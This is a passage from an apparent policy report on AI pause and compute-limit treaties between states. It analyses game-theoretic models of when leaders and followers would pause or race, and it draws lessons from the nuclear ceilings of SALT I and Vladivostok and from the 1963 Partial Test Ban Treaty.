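| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |
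| The leader expects 55% of the control at stake in a race, instead of 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

Gan's game stops applying at month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, when too little time remains for a cheating state to catch up. This does not mean that cooperation breaks down then. Halving the monitoring cost would let a leader and a follower with equal compute start an agreement, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

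Gan describes the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. It also doesn't show that Plan A's five-year pause would fail. Gan's pause starts at an earlier stage of AI development, and Plan A would give an agreement more time by slowing compute growth to half the rate in Gan's example. The more useful finding is that a stable gap between the best American and Chinese models wouldn't show that the American position was secure, because compute stocks would also matter.

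The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower passes the leader's frozen capability, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, because it does research much faster. The follower's cheating therefore threatens the leader's advantage if a temporary lead can be used, say in a military confrontation, but not if all that matters is reaching the top first.

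Gan reports another version that uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of danger. In this version, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. The agreement therefore works only between those two points, a period of about four months.

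### When the leader pauses and the follower races

Roussel and colleagues use a simpler model, with one decision and no inspectors. Each of two states either pauses, which removes the risk of losing control, or races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. The 15% is their judgment, based on surveys of AI researchers whose answers varied widely. Four quantities then determine what happens:

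- the capability gap between the states;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control of the technology, where 1 equals the value of winning safely;
- uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, which makes the result depend less on the gap.

There are four possible outcomes. In Preemption, both states race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, both pause if each is confident that the other will, and both race otherwise. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

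With the winner's advantage set at 1, uncertainty at 0.1 and the gap at 0.2, the formulas give the leader an 88% chance of winning if both states pause or both race. If the follower races while the leader pauses, the follower's chance rises from 12% to 38%.

Now suppose that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good. If the follower pauses, its payoff is 0.12. If it races, its payoff is 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.15, so it races. The leader knows this and still prefers to pause, because two states racing would be more dangerous. Its payoff is 0.45 if it pauses and 0.30 if it races.

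The outcome in this case depends on how much harm losing control would cause. Both states race if the harm is below about 1.35, only the leader pauses if it is between 1.35 and 3.56, and both pause if it is above 3.56. Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 reduces the level of harm at which the follower pauses from 3.56 to about 2.2. Doubling the uncertainty instead reduces it to about 1.6, because being ahead or behind then matters less. So a follower may be easier to persuade to pause if it believes that losing the race would be tolerable, or that nobody knows how to win.

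With no gap between the two sides, under the same formulas, a mutual pause becomes possible at a cost of about 1.6. But if the cost is below about 8.9, a mutual race is also stable, so each side has to trust the other to pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see losing control of AI as a greater harm. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments began setting up in 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how any government weighs the harm of losing control against the benefit of winning. Setting up a testing institute also requires a government to give up much less than stopping development would, so it is weak evidence of whether that government would pause.

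### Whether a likely winner would join

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, consider security devices that would let AI chips prove what they had done, or refuse to break agreed rules. Their model asks when a state would do better inside an agreement than outside it. The payoff from an equal agreement is 1, and losing a race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state joins if:

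value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5, where joining the treaty is worth 1, and that a race might carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. Staying out is then worth 1.35 times the chance of winning, so a state joins if its chance of winning is below 74%.

They also say that a state with an 80% chance might join, given plausible values. With their own example values, it wouldn't:

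- 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, which is more than the 1 it would get from joining;
- if winning is still worth 1.5, it joins once the chance of catastrophe is above about 17%;
- if the chance of catastrophe is still 10%, it joins if winning is worth less than about 1.39;
- if winning is worth 2, it joins only if the chance of catastrophe is above 37.5%.

Their claim still holds for a state that takes the danger a little more seriously than the one in the example. As a shortcut, they also say that cooperation is stable, whatever a state's chance of winning, if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning. This does not follow from the formula, which gives a threshold of 1 minus that fraction. If the value of winning is 1.5, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed a third, not two-thirds.

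Aarne and Petrie admit that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as equal to catastrophe, since most governments would rather lose to a rival state than see AI destroy both. If losing were worth 0.5, staying out would be worth 1.17 to the leader, which has an 80% chance of winning, and it would join the treaty only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 23%. The follower, with a 20% chance of winning, would get just 0.27 from staying out in the original example, so it would join gladly. Only the leader would need persuading, perhaps with concessions.

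The type of agreement also affects how safe the leader's position would be. If the devices only report violations, the other state can respond quickly to cheating, but both states still have large stocks of chips that they could use to race at any moment. If the devices block violations, cheating is harder, but a state that found a way around them could get far ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

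### Why the models disagree

In the worked case from Roussel and colleagues, the leader is willing to pause and the follower refuses, while the reverse happens in Aarne and Petrie's model. The results differ because an agreement affects the lead differently in the two models. When both states pause in the first model, one of them still wins in the end, and the leader keeps its 88% chance. Aarne and Petrie give both states the same payoff inside the agreement, so the leader gives up its advantage by signing. If their leader could keep its 80% chance without the risk of catastrophe, it would sign, because signing would be worth 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2, compared with 1.08 outside the agreement.

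Gan's results on the follower agree with those of Roussel and colleagues. A follower that expects to lose a race gains less from a pause that preserves the gap, which is why raising the leader's expected share of control from 50% to 55% makes the agreement end eight months earlier. But a wider lead also gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. Gan treats these effects separately, so the model does not show whether a wider lead would make an agreement easier or harder overall.

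In the models by Roussel and colleagues and by Aarne and Petrie, more danger always makes restraint more attractive. Gan's high-risk version is the exception, and it quantifies the earlier doubt about whether a frightened state would punish cheating by racing again.

None of the models includes the danger that inspectors would spy, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Gan counts only the money and effort spent on monitoring. The models also leave out third states, but a five-year pause would probably have to bind them too, since Scher and colleagues thought the next closest state could catch up in a couple of years. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would leave less room for a pause.

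These models leave out the height of the threshold, which is the most important omission for a negotiator. Each state in them chooses only between restraint and racing, but a real limit could stop one state and not another. In the three-state example, only the leader had to cut back at 10^26, which would put it in much the same position as Gan's halted leader, with a rival still advancing behind it. A leader that cared mainly about keeping its lead might therefore prefer 10^25, which would also restrict both rivals, provided it could keep using the models it had already trained.

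## Nuclear ceilings set near planned forces in SALT I and at Vladivostok

The United States and the Soviet Union did bargain over how high a limit should be. Their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) ran from 1969 to 1979 and produced ceilings on long-range nuclear weapons. The American government has declassified many of its memos and meeting notes, so researchers can compare the ceilings with what it planned to build. Evidence about Soviet plans is weaker, because most of it comes from American intelligence estimates and American notes of what Soviet leaders said.

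### What the negotiators counted

The talks covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land, ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. For missiles, negotiators counted launchers (silos and submarine tubes). Satellites could photograph silos, as well as submarines under construction, but not spare missiles stored in warehouses. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for one evening in November 1974 records the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, telling President Gerald Ford that he did not need American assurances about compliance because each side could see what the other was doing.

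Launchers were a rough measure of destructive power, and a ceiling on them did not account for either side's advantage. The United States had begun fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry about twice the total payload, or throw weight.

### The freeze of 1972

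Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first agreement, SALT I, in Moscow in May 1972. Its limits on offensive weapons froze missile launchers for five years at roughly the number each country had or was already building. The United States could keep 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union 1,618. The starting figures for submarine launchers were 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. Under the treaty's Protocol, each country could go above its submarine figure only by retiring older launchers, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

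The Defense Department's history *SALT II* gives the limit on American submarine launchers as 744, which is probably a slip for 710. The United States had 656 submarine launchers and could trade in 54 old Titan missiles for more. Two aides to Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, also put the American total under the agreement at 1,710 (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt (1974), in *SALT Fact Sheet*), the sum of 1,054 land-based launchers and 656 submarine launchers. Trading Titans for submarine launchers would not change that total.

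The freeze did little to limit the forces the United States planned to build. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared to help defend the deal at home, argued that the United States had no intention of building more land-based missiles and that its next missile submarine was not due until the 1980s, or 1978 at the earliest. The only offensive programme under way was MIRVs, which the agreement did not limit. They would raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force, the main American ICBMs, from about 1,100 to 2,100 without a new silo. The agreement also left out bombers, of which the United States had about 450 and the Soviet Union 190.

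The Soviet Union was building quickly, and Kissinger's office estimated that in five years it could have 80 to 85 modern missile submarines with more than 1,000 missiles. The agreement allowed 62 submarines and 950 missiles. The agreement's effect on land-based missiles was less certain, as the same officials conceded that the Soviets might not have intended to exceed their existing numbers anyway.

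The administration had reason to make the Soviet build-up look fast and the American sacrifice small in these talking points. But admitting that Washington had nothing to build was awkward, because it invited the reply that the United States had accepted permanent inferiority in numbers. Kissinger's office expected this to be one of the main criticisms.

The agreement's five-year term also suited American plans. Kissinger's office noted that the new submarine, a longer-range missile and a new bomber would be maturing at about the time it expired. A ten-year freeze at the same numbers might have interfered with those programs.

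The two governments had also tried to limit MIRVs. Washington wanted to restrict testing and deployment, while Moscow wanted to restrict production and deployment but refused the inspections needed to check production. American officials said they preferred limits that could be verified, but self-interest would have led each side to the position it took. A testing ban would have hurt the Soviet Union, which had not finished its tests, while a production ban would have hurt the United States, which already had a working design.

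### How the next ceilings became 2,400 and 1,320

When American officials began planning the next agreement in 1972, they started from existing forces. According to the Defense Department, a committee chaired by Kissinger considered equal ceilings on delivery vehicles, meaning missile launchers and heavy bombers together, at three levels:

- 2,500, the Soviet total, which Kissinger thought would be the easiest to negotiate, though he was unsure Congress would pay to build up to it;
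- 2,200, the American total, which he doubted Moscow would accept because only the Soviet Union would have to cut;
- about 1,500, which he thought would improve the strategic balance but which needed more work before anyone could propose it.

By October 1974 the United States had proposed a ceiling of 2,200 for each side by 1983. Brezhnev wanted 2,400 by 1985, with the United States held to 2,200 in the meantime to make up for its allies' missile submarines.

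Before Ford met Brezhnev near Vladivostok in November 1974, Sonnenfeldt sent Kissinger a briefing to sign for Ford (*Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*). In it Kissinger told Ford that even a ceiling of 2,200 missiles and bombers would have "virtually no effect" on American weapons programmes in the near term. That ceiling left room for 1,000 Minutemen, 496 missiles on Poseidon submarines, 240 on the new Trident submarines and 240 new B-1 bombers. These total 1,976, so the United States could also keep more than 200 older bombers and submarine missiles.

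The ceiling on MIRVed missiles was already nearly settled. The United States had proposed 1,320 because that number accommodated its own plans, and Brezhnev had accepted it. The ceiling was far above what the Soviet Union had, but Kissinger thought it could build even more without a limit. Another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records an earlier exchange in which Kissinger described a proposal for the United States to add 100 MIRVed missiles while the Soviet Union built up to 750. He warned that without an agreement the United States could add 500.

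The main issue left at Vladivostok was the last 200 American launchers. Ford insisted on the right to reach 2,400 by 1985. According to the Ford Library's *Vladivostok Summit* (1974), a file of notes from the talks, Kissinger admitted to Brezhnev that these 200 would be old bombers and submarine missiles of little use against the Soviet Union. On strategic grounds, Kissinger would have preferred an unequal deal, with more launchers for the Soviets and more MIRVs for the Americans. Ford replied that he could not get Congress or the public to accept unequal totals.

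Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, said his government, too, would face questions at home about American aircraft based in Europe and British and French nuclear forces. Ford offered to give up the submarine base at Rota in Spain, and the two sides agreed to build no new silos. The final ceilings were equal and excluded allied forces.

The next morning they argued about limits on weapons that neither side seemed to be planning. Ford was willing to give up aircraft-launched ballistic missiles with a range above 3,000 kilometres if the Soviet Union put MIRVs on no more than 200 of its heavy missiles, the largest class of ICBM. Kissinger said he didn't think the Soviets wanted more than 200. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 24 November records that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told his delegation that Kissinger was right. Brezhnev answered that this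 might be so, but they should keep the right to exceed 200.

They dropped both limits. Kissinger said he would bet any amount that neither country would use the freedom it had just kept. He was right about the United States but wrong about the Soviet Union, which eventually deployed 308 SS-18 heavy missiles, each counted as carrying ten warheads under the 1991 START treaty. Dobrynin may not have known what the Soviet military wanted. Either way, Brezhnev's choice fits the earlier argument about margins, and the margin proved useful.

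### The ceilings against the forces

The figures below come from Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's office, the National Security Council (1974) minutes for 2 December, and Ford's memoir, which the Ford Library excerpts. The Soviet projections are American estimates.

| Ceiling | American forces and plans | Soviet forces and expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1972, ICBM launchers: US 1,054, USSR 1,618 | 1,054; no plans for more | 1,618 built or under construction; further growth uncertain |
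| 1972, submarine launchers: US 656 (710 with trade-ins), USSR 740 (950 with trade-ins) | 656; no new submarine before 1978 | About as many modern launchers as the US; more than 1,000 expected by 1977 |
| 1974, delivery vehicles: 2,400 each | 2,300; "essentially no constraint" on planned deployments | 2,500; low, middle and high projections all above 2,400 |
| 1974, MIRVed missiles: 1,320 each | Almost half of all missiles; 1,450 planned by fiscal year 1983 | None deployed; projections above 1,320 |

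Only the last ceiling, 1,320, was clearly below an American plan. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt counted 1,450 missiles by adding 600 Minutemen, 154 planned MX ICBMs, 480 Poseidons and 216 Tridents. They concluded that the ceiling was about 10% too low to fit them all. Yet Kissinger had told Ford a few weeks earlier that 1,320 incorporated American plans. The difference may be due to the MX, which his briefing didn't mention. It did mention Minuteman, Poseidon and Trident, which total 1,296.

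The required Soviet cut was also small. Going from 2,500 to 2,400 launchers removes only 100, although Ford later wrote that Moscow would have to remove about 300. Jan Lodal, the National Security Council aide who helped write the fact sheet, assumed the Soviets would reach 2,400 by retiring two types of ICBM that dated from before 1964 (Lodal, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*).

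### Were the ceilings too high?

An editorial in Aviation Week (1974) criticised the Vladivostok accord for letting both countries do "pretty much what they already contemplated" in modernising their forces.

Some American officials treated the ceiling as a target. *U.S. view of Vladivostok* (1974), published in the New Zealand newspaper The Press that December, reported that General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, favoured building up American forces within the limits. In the remarks it quoted, Brown said more vaguely that the United States must keep its arsenal adequate within the agreed constraints, and he called the accord a first step towards reductions. Ford was blunter in private, telling the National Security Council that having set a cap, they now had to fight to keep American forces up to the agreed level. Kissinger added that if Congress refused, it would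 be buying "perceived inferiority".

Critics also said the ceilings limited the wrong thing. As the Defense Department explains, both countries could still add MIRVs and improve accuracy, so the arms race moved from the number of missiles to what each missile could do. MIRVs also made striking first more advantageous, because one missile could destroy several others in their silos. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, thought an equal number of launchers did not make the two forces equal. He worried about accurate Soviet missiles with large payloads, and his department wanted a limit on throw weight.

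Schlesinger nevertheless defended the accord, as did everyone else at the December meeting. Ford said he would have liked a ceiling of 1,700 or 2,000, but pointed out that the lowest intelligence projection of future Soviet forces was above 2,400, so the accord would hold the Soviet Union below what it was expected to build. William Colby, the CIA director, said the same was true of MIRVs, but warned that many of the projections were matters of judgement and open to challenge. The claim that Vladivostok restrained the Soviet Union depends almost entirely on those projections.

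Kissinger thought no lower number had been available. He said Washington could have got a lower MIRV limit only by starting a large programme of its own, and the Soviets would not have agreed once they saw that Congress was unwilling to pay for it. He also argued that reductions needed an agreed starting point, which did not exist while forces were still growing. The accord committed both sides to begin talks by 1980–81 on further limits and possible reductions.

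He also argued that the difference between 2,400 and 2,200 did not matter, because either number left both countries with far more than enough weapons to destroy each other. The administration kept this argument private, and Schlesinger asked his colleagues not to make it in public while they were trying to get a defence budget through Congress.

### Carter's proposal and SALT II

Jimmy Carter tried to lower the Vladivostok ceilings in March 1977, two months after taking office. He sent his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, to Moscow with a proposal to lower the ceiling on delivery vehicles from 2,400 to between 1,800 and 2,000, and the ceiling on MIRVed missiles from 1,320 to between 1,100 and 1,200. It would also have limited each side to 550 MIRVed ICBMs and halved the Soviet heavy missile force to about 150. Brezhnev rejected it within days, and also rejected an alternative that kept the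 Vladivostok numbers and postponed the hardest disputes.

The cuts would have fallen more heavily on the Soviet Union. Although the president wanted deep cuts, he set the limit on MIRVed ICBMs, the weapon that worried him most, at 550, exactly the number the United States already had. The United States would have had to abandon the MX, but it had no modern heavy missiles to give up. The Soviet Union was still deploying its own MIRVed ICBMs and had 608 by 1979.

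Soviet leaders also objected that Carter was reopening numbers that Brezhnev had settled with Ford. Kissinger had told the National Security Council in 1974 that the accord would be hard for Brezhnev, because every weapon he gave up came "out of somebody's pocket". If Kissinger was right, Brezhnev would not have wanted to ask the same people to give up more.

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It started from the Vladivostok ceiling of 2,400 delivery vehicles, which would fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The ceiling of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles remained, but it now also covered bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. Within it, each side could have up to 1,200 MIRVed missiles, of which no more than 820 could be ICBMs.

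According to data the two governments exchanged, the United States had 2,283 delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union had 2,504. To reach 2,250, the United States would have had to remove 33 and the Soviet Union 254. Four and a half years of bargaining after Vladivostok had lowered the main ceiling by about 6%.

The Senate never voted on SALT II because Carter asked it to put the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still said they would respect its main limits for the time being. Large cuts came only with START, which reduced each side to 1,600 delivery vehicles. Its negotiators reused the SALT categories of launchers and bombers, which gives some support to Kissinger's argument about a starting point. But the Soviet collapse makes it hard to know how much the earlier ceilings contributed to the cuts.

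### What carries over to a compute limit

SALT supports the expectation that a leading state will accept a limit that fits its own plans. It also suggests that a follower might agree if the limit leaves it room to catch up. Kissinger told Brezhnev that the Soviet Union would be able to catch up in MIRVs during the agreement, and a prohibition threshold of 10^27 FLOP could give China a similar chance if American developers were already training at that level.

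Domestic pressure for equal limits may carry over too. Ford could not defend unequal totals at home, even when the inequality favoured the United States in MIRVs. A single compute threshold avoids that problem because it is equal on its face. A follower could still complain about allies, as Brezhnev did, since several allied countries could each train models up to the limit and share them.

A compute threshold close to both sides' plans would be harder to set. American and Soviet totals of missile launchers and heavy bombers in 1974 were within 10% of each other, so a ceiling of 2,400 was close to both. If American developers plan training runs ten times larger than Chinese ones, no threshold can be close to both countries' plans. The plans are also less settled than they were for missiles. In 1974 the US government knew roughly how many MIRVed missiles it meant to have in 1983, but an AI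 developer's plans for its largest run can change within months.

Both kinds of limit leave room for improvement in whatever they do not count. MIRVs almost doubled the warheads on the Minuteman force without adding a launcher, and better algorithms increase effective compute even faster without adding training compute. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for about ten years, the period the Vladivostok accord was meant to cover, would allow about 59,000 times as much effective compute at the end as at the start. That trend may not last, but much slower gains would still weaken a fixed ceiling.

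Disagreement over definitions can also undo an agreed ceiling. At Vladivostok, Ford agreed to count each long-range ballistic missile carried by an aircraft towards the 2,400, but Brezhnev said only "missiles" when he summed up the deal. Five days later the Soviets delivered a draft that counted every air-to-surface missile with a range above 600 kilometres. Lodal advised Kissinger to challenge this because the United States was developing a cruise missile for its bombers, and each bomber might carry 10 to 20. At 20 each, 120 bombers would have used up the whole American ceiling. The rule for counting distilled models could matter as much in an AI treaty.

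The biggest difference from an AI treaty is that satellites could count the launchers SALT limited, so SALT did not need inspectors at silos. Training compute is more like the number of warheads inside a missile, which Brezhnev said nobody could count. Kissinger's solution was to count every missile of a MIRVed type as one MIRVed missile, whatever it carried, but Lodal still expected verification of MIRVs to be perhaps the main obstacle to a treaty.

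Negotiators could try a rule for AI like the one used for missile silos, treating any cluster of chips that could exceed the threshold within a few months as if it had already done so. Counting silos this way had few drawbacks because silos had no civilian use. An AI rule would also cover data centres that only serve customers, and it would miss clusters too small for satellites to find.

Discovering a violation late would also be worse under an AI treaty than under SALT. A country with too many launchers can destroy the extra ones while the other side watches, as SALT required for older launchers being replaced. A model trained above the threshold is a file that anyone who has it can copy, so closing the data centre afterwards would not undo the violation.

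Finally, nuclear and compute ceilings address different dangers. Each superpower feared the other's weapons, so even a high ceiling had some value because each side then knew the most it would have to face. Ford had put off decisions on his defence budget until he knew the outcome of the Vladivostok summit. Supporters of a compute treaty fear the models themselves, whoever trains them. If the danger begins well above today's largest runs, a ceiling near current plans would prevent it by stopping growth. But if Scher and colleagues are right to want a limit below existing runs, a ceiling set near planned levels, as the 2,400 limit was, would permit the training they are trying to stop.

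## The 1963 test ban and the states that still needed atmospheric tests

Nine years before SALT I, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Most other governments joined them. France, which had been testing for a few years, refused, and so did China, which had not yet exploded a bomb. China accused the three powers of banning tests they could do without. A fast follower could make the same complaint about a compute treaty, so it matters how far China was right.

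### What the treaty banned

The three foreign ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and under Water* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1964) prohibits any nuclear explosion in those three environments but allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing state's border. In the preamble, the three governments say they want to end all tests for all time but set no date.

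Any amendment to the treaty needs the consent of all three founders, much as the draft by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China a veto over changes to a compute threshold. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The parties also promise not to take part in anyone else's banned tests, so none of them could help France or China test above ground.

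The treaty has no provision for inspectors and no number. Negotiators had only to agree which environments to close.

### How far testing moved underground

The table's totals are sums of the yearly counts in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*. The atmospheric column includes a few underwater tests, and the American figure includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

| State | Atmospheric, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Atmospheric, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
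|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The three founders carried out 593 nuclear explosions by the end of 1963 and 1,199 afterwards, so the treaty did not stop them from developing weapons.

The three states had moved their testing underground to different degrees, though. All three had paused testing from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. From then until the end of 1963, the United States did 110 of its 153 tests underground, while the Soviet Union did 136 of its 138 in the atmosphere. Britain did only two, both underground at the American site in Nevada, where it did all its later tests too.

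### Did the leaders ban what they no longer needed?

This reading fits the United States fairly well. Most American tests were already underground, and President Kennedy said underground testing would continue, according to Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would support the treaty in the Senate only with four safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric testing quickly, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. Kennedy agreed. American underground tests rose from 43 in 1963 to 56 in 1968.

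Even so, the Chiefs did not think underground tests could fully replace atmospheric ones. They told senators that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons and would probably keep that lead under the treaty. They accepted this because they thought other American advantages made up for it.

The Soviet Union is a much worse fit. It had tested underground only twice when it gave up atmospheric testing, the method it had used to develop almost all its weapons. It carried out 79 tests in 1962, none in 1963 and 9 in 1964, and its yearly total did not come close to the American one until 1971.

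The Soviet Union, however, had just conducted more than 60% of all its atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962, including one of about 50 megatons, far larger than anything a country has since exploded underground. The United States added 39 atmospheric tests in 1962, and that year's worldwide total of 178 tests is still the record. Both governments may have found the ban easier to accept once they had the results. They need not have planned it that way, since neither could have counted on a treaty when the series began. But developers who saw a compute treaty coming would have an obvious reason to do their largest training runs before it took effect.

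Problems with verification also led the negotiators to the same line. Washington and Moscow had tried for years to ban all tests, and failed largely because they could not agree on inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Other countries can collect the debris from an atmospheric test, but they may have only seismic data from an underground one. Fedchenko notes that seismic data alone still cannot strictly prove that an explosion was nuclear, and that nobody reported radioactive traces after North Korea's tests of 2009 and 2016.

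The leading states banned the tests they could detect, which were also the ones the United States could most easily replace, and the record does not show how much each consideration mattered. The same problem came up with MIRVs, which SALT I did not limit.

Fear of fallout was a separate motive, and probably the strongest one in public. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands, Castle Bravo, contaminated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United Nations describes the treaty negotiations as largely a response to international concern about fallout. Iraq's delegate told a United Nations committee that eight non-aligned countries had prepared the way by constantly pressing the major nuclear powers. These governments wanted underground tests banned too, but exempting them made sense to anyone concerned mainly about fallout.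 However, many underground tests also leaked radioactive material, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than China's. Each founder could accept an end to its atmospheric tests, and the United States gave up the least. The Soviet Union had conducted only two underground tests before the treaty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that none of the three still needed atmospheric tests.

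### China's refusal

On 31 July 1963, before the treaty was formally signed, China issued a statement accusing the three powers of trying to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly and bind the hands of all the peace-loving countries". It also objected that separating a halt to testing from a ban on the weapons themselves made it legal for the three powers to go on making, storing and using bombs. Taiwan Today, a publication from the rival government in Taiwan, quoted the statement at length.

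A week later China's envoy in Warsaw complained to the American ambassador that the treaty "legalizes" American underground testing while restricting other countries, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963). The New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Blackmail* reports that Chinese broadcasters had already used Kennedy's own case for the treaty against him, saying he had told Americans it would help maintain their nuclear capabilities.

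China proposed a much broader plan in place of the test ban. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, every country would renounce nuclear weapons and destroy its stockpiles. The first steps would include closing foreign military bases, creating nuclear-free zones and ending all tests, including underground ones.

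China's quarrel was partly with Moscow. The Wilson Center records that China had warned the Soviet government not to accept obligations on its behalf, and had argued that socialist countries could not depend on the nuclear weapons of one socialist state. The Soviet government answered that two or three bombs would solve nothing for China and would bring "a great exhaustion of the Chinese economy", according to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*.

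China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and cited as proof the several dozen underground tests the United States had conducted since the treaty. Fedchenko's count of 45 American tests in 1964 alone supports the claim.

China was therefore right that the leaders would keep improving their weapons. Its claim about a monopoly was weaker, because the treaty let new nuclear states test underground too. India, which had ratified in October 1963, did so in 1974. But this option would have been of little use to China in 1963, because it had no experience of either kind of test and needed results soon.

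China's alternative plan is also poor evidence of what it would have signed. The nuclear powers were never going to agree to destroy their arsenals, so China could propose this without having to give anything up. When a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in September 1996, China signed on the first day, eight weeks after its 45th and last test. France signed the same day, eight months after its own last test.

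### France's refusal

Charles de Gaulle, the French president, thought the treaty had almost no effect on other states. It "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us", he told reporters in July 1963, according to Time's *Ring-Around-the-Rockets*. He said France would go on arming itself because without its own force it would lose its security and independence. Time's *Apres Moi?* quotes him later joking that having so many states sign when they could not test was "a little bit like asking someone not to swim across the Channel".

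CVCE's *Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle (Paris, 11 April 1961)* (2012) notes that de Gaulle declared France would keep testing in the Sahara two years before the treaty. Washington expected him to reject the treaty. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* covers a telegram asking the American negotiator in Moscow to persuade the Russians not to comment if he did. Kennedy was also writing to de Gaulle about possible American nuclear assistance, in deliberately vague wording. In public, Kennedy suggested that the United States might share technology that would spare France further tests, depending on what cooperation France offered. In *Time*'s assessment, de Gaulle did not want to owe the Americans anything, especially if he had to give up an independent force in return. Britain had accepted that kind of help, which is a large part of why it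 gave up so little under the treaty.

France could already test underground in 1963. Five of its nine tests by the end of that year were underground, in Algeria, and it carried out eight more underground tests there by 1966. Then it moved to the Pacific and went back to testing in the atmosphere. It had to leave its sites in newly independent Algeria by 1967, and it was working towards a hydrogen bomb, whose much larger explosions are harder to contain underground. France tested its first hydrogen bomb over the Pacific in 1968, a year after China had tested one in the atmosphere. The tests each country needed depended on the weapon it wanted next, and a state's need for large training runs could likewise change with the AI system it wants next.

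After the 1963 treaty, France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Together they carried out 69 atmospheric tests from 1964 onwards.

### What refusal cost and what the treaty achieved

The consequences for China and France were mostly diplomatic, and neither lost its weapons programme. The State Department said China had exposed itself to the indignation of most of the world's people, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. France's neighbours strongly opposed its nuclear force, and Time reported criticism that de Gaulle was isolating the country, which he denied. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over fallout in the Pacific, and France moved its tests underground after 1974. The lawsuit probably contributed to that move, but by then France had already been testing in the atmosphere over the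 Pacific for eight years.

The treaty did far more about fallout than about the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 117 atmospheric tests in 1962, and there have never been more than ten worldwide in any year since 1963. FBIS's *Daily Report Supplement World Reaction Series*, a survey by an American monitoring service, shows that newspapers and governments that welcomed the agreement in July 1963 often doubted it would have much effect without France and China. They were too pessimistic about fallout, as none of the treaty's three founders has tested in the atmosphere since.

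Those who wanted a broader ban were right to worry. Pakistan's government planned to sign with a public warning that the treaty would become "empty and worthless" unless a ban on underground tests followed quickly, according to a document held by the University of Maryland. Washington and Moscow did not agree to limit underground tests until 1974, when they set a cap of 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Together they carried out 530 more tests from 1976 until each stopped testing. The 1996 ban on all tests has still not entered into force, because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so, according to the Arms Control Association.

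### A compute limit with a way round it

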